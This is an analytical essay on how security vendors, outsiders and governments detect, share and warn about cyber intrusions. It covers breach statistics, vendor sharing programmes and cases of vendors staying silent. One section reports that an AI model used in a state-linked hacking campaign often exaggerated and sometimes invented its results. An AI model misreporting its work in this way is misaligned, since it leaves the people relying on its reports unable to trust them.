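### What IBM's survey found

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* is based on research into breached organisations rather than one firm's investigations. It covers a similar question and calls the outsiders "benign third parties", who include security researchers, police and consultants. Its results are surprisingly close to Mandiant's.

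| Who revealed the breach | IBM, 2024 edition | IBM, 2025 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victim's own staff or tools | 42% | 50% |
| Benign third party | 34% | 31% |
| Attacker | 24% | 19% |
| Third party, leaving out attacker-announced cases | 45% | 38% |

The agreement between IBM's and Mandiant's figures means less than it seems to, because IBM includes many breaches that aren't attacks, while Mandiant covers only targeted attacks. In IBM's 2025 edition, malicious or criminal attacks caused 51 percent of breaches, human error 26 percent and IT failures 23 percent. Finding a database left open on the internet is easier than finding a spy, but a researcher who does either counts as a third party.

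The two series also disagree about the recent past. In IBM's, the share of breaches that victims' own teams found rose from 33 percent in the 2023 edition to 42 percent in the 2024 edition, while in Mandiant's it fell from 46 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2024. From both datasets, it is reasonable to think that outsiders reveal a large minority of the breaches that come to light, perhaps a third or two fifths. The datasets differ too much for anyone to give a more precise figure or to apply that share to espionage.

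### Do outsiders find intruders more slowly?

Kutscher breaks down Mandiant's 14-day median dwell time for 2025 by who revealed the intrusion. The median was 9 days when victims found the intrusion, 7 when attackers announced it, and 25 when it came to light through external notification, though a chart in the same report shows 26. External notifications therefore appear to come nearly three times as late as victims' own discoveries.

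Kutscher also describes the 25 days as a significant increase from 11 days in 2024, but the 11 days included ransom notes, which usually come early, as well as outsiders' warnings. Mandiant put the 2024 median for outsiders' warnings alone at 26 days. The new figure is very unlikely to include ransom notes, because their median of seven days would have pulled it well below 26, so the time before an outsider's warning has barely changed.

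Outsiders can reveal only the intrusions that victims haven't already found, and those are often the hardest to detect. The longer detection times for intrusions revealed by outsiders therefore don't show that outsiders are slow. Suppose 100 intruders break into different organisations, and 70 are noisy and 30 are quiet. Each day, a victim has a 7 percent chance of finding a noisy intruder and a 0.1 percent chance of finding a quiet one, while outsiders have a 1.5 percent chance of finding either kind.

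| | Victims | Outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy intruders found | 58 | 12 |
| Quiet intruders found | 2 | 28 |
| Median dwell time when found | 9 days | 25 days |

These invented chances reproduce both of Mandiant's medians and the outsiders' 40 percent share. But in this example, outsiders are 15 times as likely as victims to find a quiet intruder on any given day, and they cut the median time to find one from about 690 days to 43. Their overall median looks poor because they find nearly all the difficult cases.

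Other explanations could produce the same medians, so the example shows only that outsiders could be very useful despite the gap. A fairer test would compare victims and outsiders on similar intrusions. Ransomware cases come closest to that, and there the order is reversed, with a median of 8 days when an outsider gave the warning and 12 when the victim found the intrusion. But outsiders gave the warning in only 15 percent of the 54 ransomware cases, or about eight, which is too few to prove much.

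Part of the delay probably comes from the outsiders. They have to work out whose network they are looking at, find someone to contact and persuade that person to listen. Even after the State Department raised the alarm in 2023, Microsoft took another week to tell the Commerce Department. Dwell time includes such delays. In a breach at the 25-day median, an outsider could have noticed on day 24 and called at once, or noticed on day 5 and spent almost three weeks finding the right person. Vendors could separate detection time from warning time by publishing how long they took to warn customers after first detecting a breach.

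IBM's survey shows a smaller gap between internal and outside discovery, but much longer times for both. Victims' own teams took 172 days on average to identify a breach, and third parties took less than 200. One reason for the longer times is that IBM reports averages, which a few very long breaches can raise sharply. If nine organisations find a breach after 10 days and a tenth finds one after 1,600, the median is 10 days and the average is 169. Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, reports that IBM's average time to identify and contain a breach rose from 241 days in the 2025 edition to 247 in the next.

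Some intrusions lasted far longer than Mandiant's overall median. Mandiant reports that about 12 percent of its 2025 cases, or 48 intrusions, lasted more than six months, and that those using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM averaged 393 days. North Koreans who took remote IT jobs under false identities went undetected for a median of 122 days, the same as spies, and Kutscher attributes the rise in the overall median largely to these two groups. The typical criminal intrusion may therefore not have become any harder to find.

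Vendors send nation-state notifications mainly about spies, so the share of espionage breaches that victims learn about from outsiders would be more useful here than the share for all intrusions. Mandiant's discovery figures separate ransomware from everything else but don't separate espionage. The closest figure is the 41 percent for cases without ransomware, which also include thieves, extortionists and the North Korean workers. The share for espionage alone could easily be higher, since spies stay quiet and victims are bad at finding quiet intruders. Mandiant presumably has the data to calculate it, because it already records both the motive and the source of discovery.

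## How do vendors share what they know with each other and with governments?

Outsiders who warn a victim have often learned about the attack from someone else. In October 2026, for example, an internet address shared by ConnectWise helped Microsoft link the break-in there to Storm-0940's password guessing. But much sharing happens inside a single company, because a large vendor holds records from thousands of customers that have never agreed to share information with each other.

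### Why a large vendor works as a hub

Many industries have an information-sharing centre, a body through which competing firms warn each other about attacks. Suppose Norvik and the neighbouring shipyard both belong to one. The shipyard can learn from Norvik's break-in only after someone at Norvik notices the intruder, which took 69 days. Norvik's managers must then decide to report it, perhaps against their lawyer's advice. The centre then sends out a bulletin, and someone at the shipyard has to read it and search the shipyard's logs.

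The vendor of Norvik's sensor doesn't have to wait for any of this, because Norvik agreed by contract to let the sensor send the vendor records automatically. It had a record of the intruder's program on 11 March, although nobody there knew yet that the program mattered. Once an analyst realizes that it does, the vendor can search the shipyard's records without the shipyard's help and send a new detection rule to every customer's sensors at once. Microsoft plans to do something similar for flaws in its own products by adding detections to Defender when it releases the fixes.

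Suppose state hackers break into 100 members of an information-sharing centre. If one in five notices and one in four of those reports it, the centre hears from five. A vendor with 30 of the 100 as customers can, after a single tip, search its records from all 30, including the about 24 that noticed nothing.

A centre has some advantages over a vendor. Its members can use any vendor's products and can pass on things that no sensor records, such as a phone call from someone pretending to be the IT department. They also have a say in how the centre works, whereas a vendor's customers have little influence over what the vendor searches for or whom it tells.

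### What a vendor leaves out at each step

Suppose the vendor finds the same program at Norvik and the shipyard and concludes that a state group is behind both intrusions. It can share the finding in several ways, and each audience gets a different part of it.

| Step | Who receives it | What they learn | What usually stays behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product detection | Every customer with the sensor | An alert if the program appears on their machines | Where the vendor first saw it |
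| Private warning | Norvik | That the group targeted or entered its systems, sometimes with accounts and dates | The other victims, and often how the vendor knew |
| Subscriber report | Paying customers | The group's habits, usual targets and indicators | Victims' names |
| Exchange with rivals | Other security vendors | Indicators with some technical context | Victims' names and the raw telemetry |
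| Government advisory | Organisations at risk | The group's methods and how to defend against them | Victims' names and secret sources |
| Public blog | Everyone, including the attacker | A summary and selected indicators | Details that would expose the vendor's methods |

Governments sometimes take part in an investigation from early on. Microsoft investigated the Russia-linked group Void Blizzard with the FBI and the two Dutch intelligence services, the AIVD and the MIVD. The Dutch services, which call the group Laundry Bear, came across it while investigating a September 2024 break-in at the Dutch police. The Dutch services could examine one victim closely, while Microsoft could look for the same group across its cloud customers.

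Microsoft's *New Russia-affiliated actor Void Blizzard targets critical sectors for espionage* shows how much detail each audience gets. Defender customers can receive an alert titled "Void Blizzard activity", and a fuller profile of the group is available inside Microsoft's security products. The public version gives the fake domains from an April 2025 phishing campaign and ready-made searches for them. It describes the campaign's targets only as more than 20 non-governmental organisations in Europe and the United States, and lists other targets by sector.

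Leaving out a name doesn't always hide the victim. Microsoft wrote that Void Blizzard had compromised several accounts at a Ukrainian aviation organisation in October 2024, and that another Russian group had targeted the same organisation in 2022. Anyone who knew about the earlier attack could probably identify the victim. Describing Norvik as "a designer of ship engines" might be just as revealing, so a careful vendor would write "manufacturing" or "transport" instead.

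Public indicators also go out of date quickly, since Void Blizzard could read the post and abandon the domains the same day. Customers can still search their old records, but Microsoft's instructions for one of its search tools cover at most 30 days of raw data. Microsoft published the post in late May 2025, so a customer who relied on that tool would have missed most of April.

### Why victims' names stay behind

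A vendor's contracts usually let it use customers' records to protect its services but require it to keep customers' identities and data confidential. The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids email and cloud providers from giving the government a customer's messages or account records without consent or a legal order, except in cases such as emergencies. Such limits contributed to the delay in naming victims to the FBI in 2023. European data protection law restricts the sharing of information about identifiable people, which can include an email or internet address.

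Vendors also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about break-ins, and victims may want them to. A company that expected its security vendor to tell competitors about a break-in might stop sending the vendor telemetry, and everyone would then learn less about attacks.

Rival vendors often don't need to share victims' names, because each can search for the attacker's traces in its own customers' records. In the earlier example of a campaign with 100 victims, one vendor covered 30 percent of them and found about 24 more after the first discovery. If three vendors each covered a random 30 percent and searched equally well, together they would find about 56 victims.

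The three vendors' separate counts would add up to 71, but 15 of those would be duplicates, because some victims use more than one vendor. Without names, nobody could tell how many were duplicates. This is one reason published totals for campaigns such as the ConnectWise compromise are so hard to reconcile. The missing names matter more for victims that none of the three vendors covers. A government might be willing to warn these victims, but the vendors can't tell it who the victims are.

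### How rival vendors exchange traces and names

In 2014 most security companies treated their knowledge of attackers as a competitive advantage. That year Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec made a handshake agreement to share some of theirs, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA*. In 2017 the arrangement became a non-profit organisation, the Cyber Threat Alliance.

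The Alliance requires its members to share intelligence, unlike most such bodies. Without that rule, each company would do best by taking everyone else's indicators and contributing nothing. Jenkins explains in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it* that members must regularly submit a certain amount of intelligence to get access to the rest. A formula scores each submission, giving more credit for prompt reports and useful context. Members can see who submitted what. The Alliance discourages them from including information about victims.

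Jenkins, who was the Alliance's chief analytic officer, put the volume at more than 3.5 million indicators a month. Palo Alto Networks' *We Can't Do It Alone* gives a figure of about 11 million "observables" a month, or roughly 15,000 an hour, so software has to handle nearly all of them. Neither total shows how many were new to the companies that received them, and addresses that every member had already blocked would add nothing.

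Members also share reports with each other, usually 24 to 72 hours before publication. They had shared more than 215 this way by the time Jenkins wrote. Early sharing may help more against state hackers than the millions of indicators do, because it gives rivals a day or more to search their customers' records before the attackers learn they have been found. In September 2026, Ikusi (2026), whose work focuses on Mexico and Latin America, joined the Alliance as an affiliate member.

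Vendors often use different names for the same group, so customers may not realise that two reports are about the same attackers, even when the vendors have the same evidence. In June 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike began publishing a list that matches their names. According to CrowdStrike (2025), they had by then compared more than 80 groups and confirmed, for example, that Microsoft's Secret Blizzard is CrowdStrike's Venomous Bear. Customers who use both companies' products can now combine what each has published about that group.

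Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* describes the list as a way to translate between naming systems, which the companies did not try to unify. It adds that Google's Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 will contribute. The list saves defenders time, but calling the project a watershed, as CrowdStrike's head of counter-adversary operations did, seems too strong. Matched groups may overlap only in part, and a wrong match would spread one company's mistake to the other's customers. The list also needs regular updates because naming systems change, as Google's did in 2026.

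### Sharing flaws before attackers use them

Microsoft also tells other security vendors about flaws in its products shortly before it releases the fixes. It does this through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which began in 2008 and has four tiers of members. The early notice gives vendors time to prepare protections for their own customers, who may need them because customers often take days or weeks to install a fix, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw.

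| Tier | Notice before the monthly update | Who belongs to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | 6 hours | Newer partners, and firms that must report flaws to others, such as a government |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Partners with no such duty |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced partners that share threat data |
| Validate | By invitation | Highly trusted partners that test Microsoft's guidance |

Members sign a confidentiality agreement and must not sell tools for attacking networks. Within 30 days of each update, they report which flaws they have protected customers against and share telemetry from those protections. Microsoft therefore learns something about attacks on its rivals' customers in return for the early notice.

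A MAPP member could pass the details to hackers. In July 2025 Chinese groups broke into organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft software for storing and sharing documents that many organisations run on their own servers. Microsoft had told MAPP members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The attacks also began on 7 July, a day before Microsoft released its first fixes. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's vulnerability research programme, thought the "likeliest scenario" was that someone in MAPP had used the information.

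A leak is plausible because the attacks began before there were fixes the attackers could have studied to learn about the flaws. But a researcher had shown at a hacking contest in May that SharePoint could be broken into, which could have prompted other people to look for the same weakness. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) treats Microsoft's response as apparent confirmation that Beijing passes MAPP information to its hackers. That goes further than the evidence, because Microsoft named no culprit and might well have restricted everyone it considered a risk if it couldn't identify the source of a leak.

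There were earlier reasons for suspicion, however. FDD, a US national security research institute, notes that Microsoft suspended a Chinese member of MAPP in 2012 for breaking the confidentiality agreement. Microsoft also reportedly suspected that another Chinese company had misused the program before the mass attacks on Exchange mail servers in 2021.

Microsoft's new limits apply to members in countries where companies must report flaws to their governments, a company spokesman said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). At first, these members were to get only a general written description, at the same time as the fixes, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*. Microsoft's current rules give them general information six hours before the fixes, but no working example of an attack.

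About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to MAPP when Microsoft imposed the limits, and Microsoft still lists Alibaba, Baidu and Antiy among its partners. A leaker with six hours and only general information would have much less to work with than one with the two weeks between 24 June and 8 July. But the limits also give honest Chinese vendors less time to prepare, so their customers may get protection later.

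### What governments share

US government agencies exchange information with companies through several groups. CISA runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, and the National Security Agency (NSA) runs the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The military's Cyber Command has a programme called Under Advisement, which exchanges unclassified technical information about foreign threats with companies. *Operationalizing a Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026), a report for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, describes the CISA and NSA efforts as useful.

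Kramer and colleagues also want these groups to give companies more intelligence that defenders can act on, mostly in unclassified form. Spy agencies often classify details of an attack to protect their sources, but the attackers already know about their own malware, so Kramer and colleagues argue that secrecy often hides the details only from defenders. This argument is convincing for a malicious file that a victim has already found. It is less convincing for an address that an agency learned by breaking into the attackers' systems, because publishing it could reveal the break-in. Kramer and colleagues would keep such sources classified, but only as an exception.

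Jenkins, who had worked at the Department of Homeland Security, wrote that the government regularly shares information but that companies are rarely impressed by it. Companies don't always share what they know, often because they fear legal trouble.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

Congress tried to reduce that fear with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shares its initials with the agency CISA but is separate from it. The Act lets companies share threat indicators and defensive measures with the government and each other. It limits their liability for doing so, exempts what they share from freedom of information requests, and preserves legal privileges, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. Before sharing an indicator, companies must remove personal information they know isn't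 directly related to the threat.

The Act was due to last ten years, and Congress let it expire on 30 September 2025. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* notes that the bill to end a government shutdown restored it on 12 November. It lapsed again at the end of January 2026, and Congress renewed it in early February, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). That renewal ran to 30 September. A stopgap funding bill then moved the date to 11 December, DiMolfetta reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

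By early November 2026 Congress had still not agreed on a long-term renewal. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long-term renewal to limit CISA, which he says has threatened free speech. The Trump administration's senior cyber officials want a simple extension. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked for ten more years, arguing that AI has shortened the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack.

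Nobody can be sure how much sharing would stop without the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warns that exchanges between companies, and even the market for some security services, "may collapse" without the Act's explicit permissions. The lapses so far are a poor test, because the longest lasted six weeks and companies had good reason to expect Congress to restore the law. Ending the Act permanently would probably hurt voluntary exchanges between companies most, since a vendor that searches its own customers' records relies mainly on its contracts.

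### When the attacker is the customer

AI developers have begun to warn victims too. A platform owner such as Microsoft usually sees a state group when the group enters a customer's account, but an AI developer may have the attackers as customers. It can then learn from their conversations with the model whom they are attacking and how.

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a hacking campaign that it had detected in its own logs in September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations around the world, with a "handful of successful intrusions", according to the published account quoted by Kramer and colleagues. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic banned the accounts, told the affected organisations and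 contacted the authorities.

Anthropic could link the 30 victims through the attackers' instructions, without having to match traces across them. But many of the organisations it warned may not have been its customers, and a warning about a foreign spy from an unfamiliar AI company is easy to mistake for a scam. An AI developer also sees only the work that attackers give to its own service. If they run a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer receives no logs.

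Security researchers criticised Anthropic's report for publishing no indicators of compromise. The omission is a serious weakness because other vendors couldn't search their customers' records for victims that Anthropic hadn't seen, and outsiders couldn't check its claim that the group worked for China. Some researchers also doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic suggested. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them.

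The 2026 ConnectWise attack makes the general claim more believable, since Microsoft saw Storm-0940's AI agents carry out many steps of an attack at far more organisations. But it doesn't confirm the 80 to 90 percent figure, which only Anthropic could measure.

### A proposed corps of security providers

Kramer and colleagues want the US government to rely on the largest vendors more formally, through an Integrated Cybersecurity Providers Corps. Security companies and major cloud providers could join if they offered high-standard services, including continuous monitoring and encryption. Members would defend "Section 9" companies, the infrastructure firms that the government considers most essential to national defence or the economy.

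Congress would direct these companies to make arrangements with members of the corps and would help pay for them, most likely from the defence budget. The government would give members intelligence, and members would send information back. A council chaired by the national cyber director, a White House official, would coordinate their work. The argument for the plan is that most companies can't defend themselves against China or Russia, while the best vendors have a better chance.

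Depending on a few firms also means one failure can affect many clients at once. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion, Microsoft missed an attack on its own service, and a customer caught it with its own detection rule. The corps would therefore be safer if each infrastructure company had two providers with different detection methods or did some of its own monitoring, though either would cost more.

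Vendors in the corps would find it harder to reassure foreign customers. Kramer and colleagues suggest that information from the corps could support offensive operations as well as defence. A European company might reasonably hesitate to send telemetry to a vendor that helps the US military choose targets. If enough foreign customers left, these vendors would miss more attacks abroad, including some that state hackers later repeat in the United States.

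The entry requirements could also shut out smaller companies that see things the largest ones miss. Huntress, which mainly protects smaller businesses, traced the misuse of the ConnectWise backup application across 162 tenants within two days. A corps limited to the largest providers would still need a way to get that sort of evidence quickly.

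## What do vendors gain or lose by warning a target?

A vendor that knows who the victims are doesn't always tell them. In 2011 Microsoft found that hackers had been copying the mail of Hotmail users, including Uighur and Tibetan leaders. It made the users choose new passwords but didn't say why. Reuters revealed this in December 2015 in *Former Employees Say Microsoft Failed to Warn Victims of Chinese Email Hack*.

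### The Hotmail intrusions of 2011

The first public sign of the attack came in May 2011, when the security company Trend Micro announced that it had found a tiny program in an email sent to someone in Taiwan. The program used a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's web pages to make Hotmail forward a copy of every incoming message to the attacker. Trend Micro found more than a thousand victims, and Microsoft fixed the flaw before the announcement.

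Microsoft also investigated that year. Two former employees told Reuters that some of the interception had begun in July 2009 and that the victims included Japanese and African diplomats, human rights lawyers and people in sensitive positions inside China.

The debate over whether to tell the victims reached Scott Charney, Microsoft's top security official, and Brad Smith, then its general counsel and now its president. The company decided to force a password reset without explaining why. Reuters later interviewed five victims. Most remembered the reset, but none had taken it as a sign that anyone had read their mail. "I thought it was normal, everybody gets it," said a Uighur émigré in Europe.

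The new passwords may not have helped much either. The attackers had used a flaw in the website to forward the mail, and the former employees thought the attackers probably controlled some victims' computers by then and could see the new passwords as they were typed. A user who knew about the attack could have warned everyone who had emailed that address and had the computer checked.

Two people familiar with the discussions said one reason Microsoft executives gave for staying silent was fear of angering the Chinese government. A person familiar with the executives' thinking agreed that they feared reprisals, but said they were worried about the effect on customers. Microsoft gave other reasons, saying that neither it nor the US government could identify the source of the attacks, that the attacks came from more than one country, and that it had considered the effect on any later investigation.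 It also believed a password reset was the fastest way to secure the accounts. A spokesman objected to Reuters' use of anonymous former employees as sources, according to Quartz's *Microsoft disputes that it covered up China’s relentless hacking of separatist activists*.

That objection is reasonable when it comes to the motive, but Microsoft confirmed the main fact, that it never told the users anyone had collected their mail. Its officials also didn't dispute that most of the attacks came from China. Uncertainty about the source is a good reason not to accuse a government, but Microsoft didn't need to identify the attackers to warn the users that someone was reading their mail.

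Microsoft announced in December 2015 that it would warn customers of state hacking, after Reuters had repeatedly asked it for comment. Microsoft wouldn't say whether the questions had influenced its decision. The questions probably sped up the decision, but other large companies had already begun sending such warnings, so Microsoft might well have followed anyway.

### What a warning can earn

Warnings can improve a vendor's reputation, but the Hotmail case shows that this incentive can be weak. Silence damages a reputation only if people find out, which in this case took four years. Peter Hickman, a former American diplomatic officer whose mail the attackers had forwarded, told Reuters that he had never suspected anything was wrong, and he was still using the account. A warning might have made him more loyal to Microsoft or led him to switch to Gmail.

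Better data is a more dependable reward for warning a target. Victims who know about an intrusion can look in places the vendor can't see and report what they find. In 2023 a call from the State Department started the search that led Microsoft to 21 other affected organisations. The Hotmail users could have let Microsoft examine their computers, but they had no reason to offer because Microsoft hadn't told them about the intrusion.

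Warnings can also bring in new business. Suppose a vendor investigating the break-in at the shipyard finds a list of the intruder's other victims that includes Norvik, which is not a customer. If the vendor calls Norvik and gives it the engineer's name and the date of the first sign-in, Norvik can act without buying anything. If the vendor says only that Norvik has a serious problem and offers a paid investigation, the warning is mainly a sales pitch. Even the helpful call may lead to a sale, because Norvik's two technicians would probably need to hire someone.

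Vendors can profit from warning strangers, but the sales motive favors companies over charities. Suppose, using invented figures, that each call costs the vendor $500 in staff time, and one company in 20 then buys an investigation that earns the vendor $20,000. The average call to a company brings in $1,000, so the vendor profits. It loses $500 on each call to a charity that can't afford an investigation, even though the charity's members may face prison if a hostile government reads their mail. Vendors could work out the real figures, since they know whom they warned and who later became a customer.

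Profit from sales can't explain every free warning. Google told Reuters in 2015 that it was sending tens of thousands every few months, and recipients could act on them by changing their settings. Trend Micro's discovery in 2011 protected users of another company's service and also advertised Trend Micro's skill. Most free warnings are probably both a public service and good marketing. This combination works well for victims who might become customers.

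### Attacks on people who can't pay

On 1 October 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, revealed that spyware had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada. Abdulaziz had been exchanging private messages with Jamal Khashoggi, a journalist who was murdered in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul the next day. Citizen Lab had found the spyware through its research on human rights abuses.

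In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) tested whether business interests affect which attacks security companies write about. One of the three is Citizen Lab's director. They collected the available public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security companies and 71 from independent research centres. They coded each report for details such as where the victims were and which state it blamed, and for how much attention it gave to civil society, which includes activists, journalists and non-governmental organisations.

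| Treatment of attacks on civil society | Company reports | Share of 629 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main focus | 22 | 3.5% |
| Secondary focus | 30 | 4.8% |
| Passing mention | 30 | 4.8% |
| No mention | 547 | 87.0% |

Only eight company reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although Citizen Lab had detected spyware infrastructure in 51 countries by 2018. When the companies attributed an attack on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres named other governments, such as Ethiopia's and Mexico's, in 11 of 17 cases.

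Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay attribute the pattern to the purpose of the reports, which is mainly to sell private intelligence and protection. Companies therefore prefer to report on attacks with novel methods, prominent victims and notorious attackers. Activists have little money, and attackers can often break into their accounts with cheap, familiar tricks. One campaign against Tibetan activists cost its operators an estimated $1,000, and no company in the study wrote about it. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, reported on the same attackers six months after Citizen Lab did, by which time their methods had become more sophisticated.

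The low share of reports about civil society, 13 percent, doesn't by itself prove that attacks on it are under-reported, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. The independent centres can't supply that figure because they choose to study civil society.

The study's evidence on the Russian group APT28 is stronger because it includes estimates of whom the group attacked. Civil society made up 21 percent of the targets in a phishing campaign that Citizen Lab analysed and 36 percent in one that the security company SecureWorks analysed. Yet only 15 of the 57 company reports on APT28 (26 percent) mentioned civil society, and two made it a priority. If each report had covered ten targets chosen at random from a pool with 21 percent civil society, about 91 percent of the reports would have included at least one civil society target (1 − 0.79^10). The realistic figure is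 lower because real campaigns concentrate on particular sectors, but it would have to be much lower to match 26 percent.

Trend Micro's 2018 report on a group called Tropic Trooper described its targets as government, healthcare, transport and high-tech industries. But the list of indicators at the end included a web domain whose name suggested Tibetan news, a clue that the group also targeted activists. Trend Micro may have left the activists out because they didn't interest its customers, or its analysts may not have followed up the name.

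Companies may also miss many of these attacks because a charity with no sensor on its computers sends no telemetry. Maschmeyer and colleagues can't fully separate what vendors fail to see from what they choose not to publish, and they describe the problem as omission rather than active discrimination. Vendors can also warn targets without publishing the details, as Google has done by sending warnings to activists without writing a report on each attack.

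No vendor seems to have published a detailed reply to the study. Their best available answer is that several vendors offer free services to civil society groups. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay welcome these services but doubt they can outweigh the market. The gap may affect businesses too. Cybersecurity Dive, which interviewed Maschmeyer, points out that companies with small security budgets can pass the risk on to the firms they supply.

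### What a warning can cost

Warning a target may force a vendor to admit a flaw in its own product. When Microsoft introduced its warnings in 2015, it told users that a notification didn't mean anyone had compromised Microsoft's systems. That is true of an ordinary phishing attack, but the Hotmail attackers had used a flaw in Microsoft's web pages, and Storm-0558 later used a Microsoft signing key. Microsoft warned Storm-0558's victims in 2023 despite the embarrassment, but a customer had discovered the intrusion, which would have made it very hard to keep quiet.

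Cloud companies still have a lot of freedom to choose which flaws they disclose. The Atlantic Council (2026) notes that they don't consistently disclose flaws they can fix without customers having to act. In 2024 Microsoft and Google announced that they would assign public identifiers to critical flaws in their cloud services, but each company decides which flaws are critical.

A warning could also help a customer sue, because it shows when the vendor knew about the intrusion and may reveal that the vendor's product was at fault. Staying silent is a legal risk too, because a victim who finds out later can ask why the vendor said nothing. It is hard to tell how much these risks matter to vendors. Reuters' account of the 2011 debate mentions fear of China but not fear of lawsuits.

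The best recent evidence on retaliation concerns Palo Alto Networks. In February 2026 the company reported that a "state-aligned" hacking group operating out of Asia had broken into government and infrastructure organisations in 37 countries. According to a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal (2026), two people familiar with the matter said that a draft had linked the group to Beijing and that executives had ordered the wording changed. A month earlier, news had emerged that China had banned software from about 15 US and Israeli security companies, including Palo Alto. The executives reportedly feared retaliation against the company's clients and against its staff in China, where it has five offices.

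Palo Alto denied this. It first said that "attribution is irrelevant", and a spokeswoman later called any link to China's purchasing rules "speculative and false". But the published report contained strong hints of a link to China. The hackers' activity fitted a time zone that includes China, and they had turned to Czech government systems after the Czech president met the Dalai Lama. A researcher at SentinelOne, another security company, linked the campaign to China. Palo Alto had also blamed Chinese hackers for other attacks as recently as the previous September. These facts fit the anonymous account better than the denial.

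If the executives did hope to avoid trouble with Beijing, they had limited success. On 6 August 2026 China's internet regulator opened a security review of Palo Alto's products, citing national security and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of Palo Alto Networks products* (2026). The review may have had nothing to do with the February report, since it came during wider tensions over technology supply chains and AI (Hess, *China launches review of Palo Alto Networks*, 2026). China might also have acted sooner or more harshly if Palo Alto had named it.

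The Strategist's *If we can't name China's cyberattacks, we lose trust in ourselves* argues that technology companies should put their national interest ahead of their financial one. That is harder for a company with engineers in Beijing. Thomas Rid, a Johns Hopkins University professor who has studied the history of attribution, told Reuters that a company with local staff has to consider their safety.

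A vendor can reduce the danger by telling victims privately which country it suspects and leaving the name out of its public reports. But private warnings become public when there are enough of them. If Microsoft had warned a thousand people in 2011, many of them activists, some would surely have told a journalist. Google had less to lose when it began its warnings in 2012 because, as Quartz notes, it had already been publicly disputing with the Chinese authorities over hacking for years. Microsoft has since publicly blamed Chinese groups for attacks in 2023 and 2026, so any fear of Beijing no longer always keeps it silent.

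Warnings can also tip off the attacker. In March 2018 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, exposed a spying campaign it called Slingshot, which had infected computers in Africa and the Middle East for at least six years. According to US officials quoted in CyberScoop's *Kaspersky’s ‘Slingshot’ report burned an ISIS-focused intelligence operation*, the US military was running it to watch members of ISIS and al-Qaeda. A former intelligence official said the exposure had probably already made the United States abandon some of the servers involved, which was standard procedure after being caught.

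A vendor can lose track of a group in the same way if its warning reaches the attacker. This risk is a reason to wait a few days while analysts find the other victims, or to leave out how the vendor saw the attack. It can hardly justify four years of silence about Hotmail, especially since Trend Micro had publicised the flaw in May 2011.

### Do vendors expose their own governments?

A Russian company exposed Slingshot, an American operation. Critics say that Western vendors rarely do the same to Western governments, and there is some evidence for this. Yoffe, Matania and Sommer (2025), in *The rise of responsible behavior*, found that Western companies' reports on Western hackers became fewer and less detailed between 2010 and 2022. They argue that national security now influences decisions that companies used to make mainly for business reasons. Western agencies may also have become harder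 to catch, so the decline doesn't by itself show that vendors are hiding what they find.

Vendors can be criticized for exposing a hacking campaign, as Google was. Its security teams exposed a nine-month campaign that used 11 powerful flaws to attack Android, Windows and Apple's iOS. Google did not say who was responsible. MIT Technology Review then revealed that a Western government had been using the flaws in a counterterrorism operation, according to CCDCOE's *Google shutting down an active counterterrorism operation (2020)*. The security researcher Michael Coppola, quoted in Pixel Envy's *When Google Burned a U.S.-Allied Counterterrorism Operation*, complained that Google had unilaterally destroyed an ally's capabilities.

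Google argued that it should always fix such flaws because somebody else would eventually use them, according to corbet's (2021) summary in *Google's top security teams unilaterally shut down a counterterrorism operation (Technology Review)*. A later case supports this. In 2026, Google and the security company iVerify published research on Coruna, a set of iPhone hacking tools that may have started as a leaked US government framework. Researchers traced it from a spyware vendor's customer to Russian hackers and then to Chinese criminals, CyberScoop reported. Two former employees of the US contractor L3Harris said their company had built at least part of it, according to Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*. If they are right, tools made for a Western government ended up in attacks on Ukraine and in mass attacks on iPhone users.

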